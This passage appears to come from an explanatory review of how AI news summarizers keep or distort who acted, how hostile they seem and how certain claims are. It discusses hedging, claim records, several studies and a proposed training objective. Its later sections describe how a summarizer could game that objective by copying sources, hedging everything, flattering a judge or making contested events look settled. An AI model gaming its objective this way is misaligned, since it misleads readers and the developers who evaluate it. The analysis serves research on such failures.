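A summary needs a different kind of hedge, one that matches how certain the source is. In the invented report, two former guards told investigators that the mayor "may have" ordered a shooting. If a model summarizes it ten times and drops "may" every time, the summaries all agree, so the method would give the claim a confidence of 1 and wrongly label it "certain". If the report stated as fact that guards had fired, but two of the ten summaries blamed somebody else, the confidence would be 0.8 and the summary would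 call it only "quite likely" that the guards had fired.

The model's own uncertainty can still be worth reporting, for instance when a badly written article doesn't make clear which of two men fired. But readers can't tell from a single "may" whether the uncertainty is the witness's or the model's. The method could perhaps be adapted by taking the hedge in step 4 from the source instead of from repeated answers. Eikema and colleagues tested it only on question answering. They mention summaries with several claims as one of the tasks still to be tried.

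### Recording who claimed what

Hedges and sources are easier to lose when they look like side remarks. *Explicit, Not Longer* tested whether they are kept more often in a labelled record. Each of 60 claims had two versions with the same content, one with the source and certainty in brackets after the claim and one with them on separate labelled lines. Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compress the claim and seven unrelated notes to a total of 25 or 12 words. A model that saw only the compressed text judged whether the claim was presented as fact, presented with its qualification, or left out.

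| Model | Qualification survived from brackets | Qualification survived from labelled lines |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |

The author then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before running the test again on Haiku. The gain was 15.6 points, almost the same as before. Making the bracketed version longer didn't help either model. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences worked about as well as labels, so the gain probably depends on how plainly a text states them.

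These budgets are far tighter than those of most news summaries, and the labels helped only a little at looser ones. The labels also did worst on claims whose sources disagreed, which is where they would matter most for contested events. Three of the six claims with the poorest results were of this kind, and they did poorly because the record had only one line for the source and both sources had to fit on it. Across all seven such claims, labels added about 12 points on Haiku and nothing on Sonnet.

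The obvious repair, which the study didn't test, is a record with room for everybody involved. For the report about the mayor it might look like this:

| Claim | Who makes it | How firmly | Who denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor ordered the shooting | two former guards | "may have" | the mayor |
| The mayor destroyed the radio logs | prosecutors | "allege" | the mayor |

A program could check that every row has its entries before a model writes the summary. It couldn't check that the entries are right.

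*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system that uses such claims to summarize several articles. A model first splits every article into short claims and copies out the passage behind each one. A program looks up each passage in the article and discards any claim whose passage it can't find. The system then groups claims that imply each other, links those that contradict each other, and selects the most important groups. Every sentence in the summary has to end with the numbers of the claims behind it. A final check compares each sentence with the original passages and repairs or removes any sentence they don't support.

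On 245 news stories with known disagreements between sources, summaries from Guan's system presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts and credited each side to its source with 73% accuracy. A rival system that also selects passages before writing presented both sides of 22%, and a model that simply wrote a summary with citations did so for 18%. The test defined a conflict as two articles giving incompatible values for the same detail, such as 30 deaths and 47. Disputes about motive, or between two people quoted in one article, may be harder.

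The system costs about eight times as much as a single request to a model and adds 65 seconds per summary, but it cut the time people needed to check a claim from 31 seconds to 9. Guan promises only that every sentence leads to a passage in a source, because the passage may not support the sentence. In news, for example, the model might copy out "protesters had thrown bottles" but omit "Police said". The final check would then compare the sentence with a passage that no longer attributes the claim to the police. Like other sentence checks, it would also miss a deleted actor.

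### Steering blame and removing slant

In earlier work, Minnema and colleagues (2023) tried to change attributions deliberately. They had models rewrite sentences from Italian news about femicide so that the sentences would seem to put more blame on the killer, without changing the facts. They trained mBART on sentences with low and high blame, in some versions adding details of the case such as the weapon and the couple's relationship. They also gave GPT-3 instructions and, in most versions, a few example pairs.

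All the methods raised the predicted blame, so attribution can be steered. But a small panel of readers gave the version that raised it most, mBART with the case details placed first, only 3.6 out of 10 for similarity to the original. Plain mBART scored 7.7, largely because it copied. The best version of GPT-3 scored 8.0 and kept most of the content, but it raised the predicted blame less.

GPT-3 also added false information. One source sentence was a quotation asking how people were supposed to feel after two deaths. The sentence didn't name an actor, but GPT-3 had been instructed to supply one. Its rewrite said that a man had killed his former wife and then his new partner, when he had killed his former partner and then himself. Training mBART also required a second model that rewrote sentences in the opposite direction, so the same work produced a tool for making a killer seem less to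 blame.

*NeuS* (2022) had models write one neutral summary from articles with different political leanings. It found that headlines were a good sign of framing, so it gave them to its models as an extra clue. It also found that framing was closely associated with how positive or negative a text was. A polarity-minimizing loss builds on that association by adding a penalty during training when the text is too positive or negative.

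In *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025), a model learns to imitate neutral summaries that experts wrote from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Two further losses push it towards neutrality, one of them by keeping the summary equally distant, presumably from the two partisan sides.

A summary can be neutral between outlets without being calibrated. If one outlet reports that the police fired first and another that the protesters did, a summary halfway between them will be wrong once a video settles the question. A model trained with a loss that penalizes negative wording can also lower that loss by hiding who acted. Fine-tuning on the BBC's one-sentence summaries also lowered measured framing, but the evaluation again didn't measure whose actions or denials the summaries kept.

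### An objective for all three attributions

No published study appears to have trained a summarizer on agency, hostility and certainty together. The following objective is only an illustration of how one might do it. Suppose that a judge gives every important act in a text three scores from 0 to 1: how clearly the text presents the party as the actor (*a*), how hostile the party seems (*h*) and how certain the act seems (*c*). For each act,

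gap = |*a* in summary − *a* in source| + |*h* in summary − *h* in source| + |*c* in summary − *c* in source|.

An act that the summary leaves out gets a fixed gap, here 0.5, because otherwise the model could avoid every penalty by omitting whatever is difficult. The model then learns to minimize

total loss = ordinary summary loss + λ × average gap,

where the ordinary loss rewards a good, short summary and λ sets how much attributions count. The judge needs finished text, so a developer would generate several summaries of each article, score them all, and train the model to prefer the one with the lowest loss.

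The rubber-bullet item has two acts, the officers' firing and the disputed bottle-throwing. Three summaries might score as follows (all scores are invented):

- the agentless summary: "Eleven people were hit by rubber bullets at a protest."
- the bottles summary: "Police fired after protesters threw bottles."
- the sourced summary: "Police hit eleven protesters with rubber bullets. They said protesters threw bottles, but witnesses denied it."

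| Text | Firing: *a*, *h*, *c* | Bottles: *a*, *h*, *c* | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 | |
| Agentless summary | 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 | left out | (1.0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75 |
| Bottles summary | 1.0, 0.3, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | (0.2 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.45 |
| Sourced summary | 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | (0 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.05 |

Most of the penalty for the bottles summary comes from certainty, which rose from 0.5 to 1.0 when the summary dropped "police said" and the denial. For the agentless summary, most of the penalty comes from agency. The order of the three seems right, but training would push a model toward easier ways to lower the loss.

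The simplest way to get a small gap is to copy the source. A model that repeated only the item's first sentence would have a gap of 0 for the firing and 0.5 for the missing bottles. Its average of 0.25 is better than the bottles summary's gap. Copying would also pass on any slant in the source, and this objective would not penalize that because it uses the source's wording as its standard.

Training can also reward a model for hedging every claim. Suppose that 60% of the claims in the training articles have a certainty of 0.4 and the rest a certainty of 1, and that the model can't yet tell them apart. If it always writes at 0.4, the average gap in certainty between summary and source is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it always writes at 1, the gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The model will learn to hedge everything, and will call proven crimes "alleged" until it can distinguish the two kinds of claim. An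 objective that penalized only overstatement would never correct this hedging.

The model may also learn what the judge scores highly instead of what readers understand. If the judge treats every "reportedly" as a sign of care, the summaries will fill up with the word. The judges that rated passive headlines as the least misleading would be even worse, since they might reward a model for hiding who acted. Developers will miss some of this if they evaluate the result with the same judge. In Guan's system, the checking model rated 88% of the citations as correct and an independent model rated 84% as correct. The drop is small, but that system only used its checker to filter sentences and was not trained to raise the checker's scores.

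Opposite errors cancel if the formula omits absolute values. For example, the sentence "Police may have fired after protesters threw bottles" lowers the certainty that police fired by 0.5 and raises the certainty that protesters threw bottles by 0.5. The signed changes add up to 0, although both errors favour the police. The absolute changes add up to 1, but their average still doesn't show which party benefits.

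### If the target is what readers conclude

The three scores treat a text as having one correct reading. If the standard is readers' judgments instead, the target is the whole spread of their answers, as in the earlier invented example about who was mainly responsible for the injuries.

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts that gives the best expected result to someone who states the true probabilities. Here the answers of the summary's readers can serve as the forecast, and the answers of the source's readers as the outcomes. One such rule is the Brier score. If a share *q* of the summary's readers gives each answer, then for every reader of the source,

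score = Σ (*q* − *y*)²,

where the sum runs over the three possible answers and *y* is 1 for the answer that reader gave and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A simpler measure, which is not a proper scoring rule, is the chance that a random reader of the source and a random reader of the summary agree, where higher is better.

| Readers' answers after the summary (police, protesters, can't tell) | Average Brier score | Chance of agreement |
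|---|---|---|
| 60%, 25%, 15% (same as the source) | 0.555 | 44.5% |
| 30%, 55%, 15% (bottles summary) | 0.735 | 34% |
| 100%, 0%, 0% (everyone blames the police) | 0.80 | 60% |

A model trained to agree with readers as often as possible would learn to make contested events look settled, because agreement is most likely when the summary persuades everybody of the majority's view. Training on the Brier score would instead reward the model for preserving the disagreement.

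The lowest possible Brier score is 0.555 rather than 0 because the source's readers disagree, and no summary can match all of them. A developer should therefore compare a summary's score with this minimum, separately for each side's supporters.

Collecting such answers for every summary during training would be far too expensive, so a program would have to predict them. The simulated readers tested so far reacted to rewording that didn't affect real people, so a summarizer trained on their answers would learn to correct shifts that real readers don't perceive. A program trained on real readers' answers would be a better basis for training. The closest example is the program that scores blame in Italian femicide news, but it predicts only the average reader's judgment, for one kind of crime in one language.
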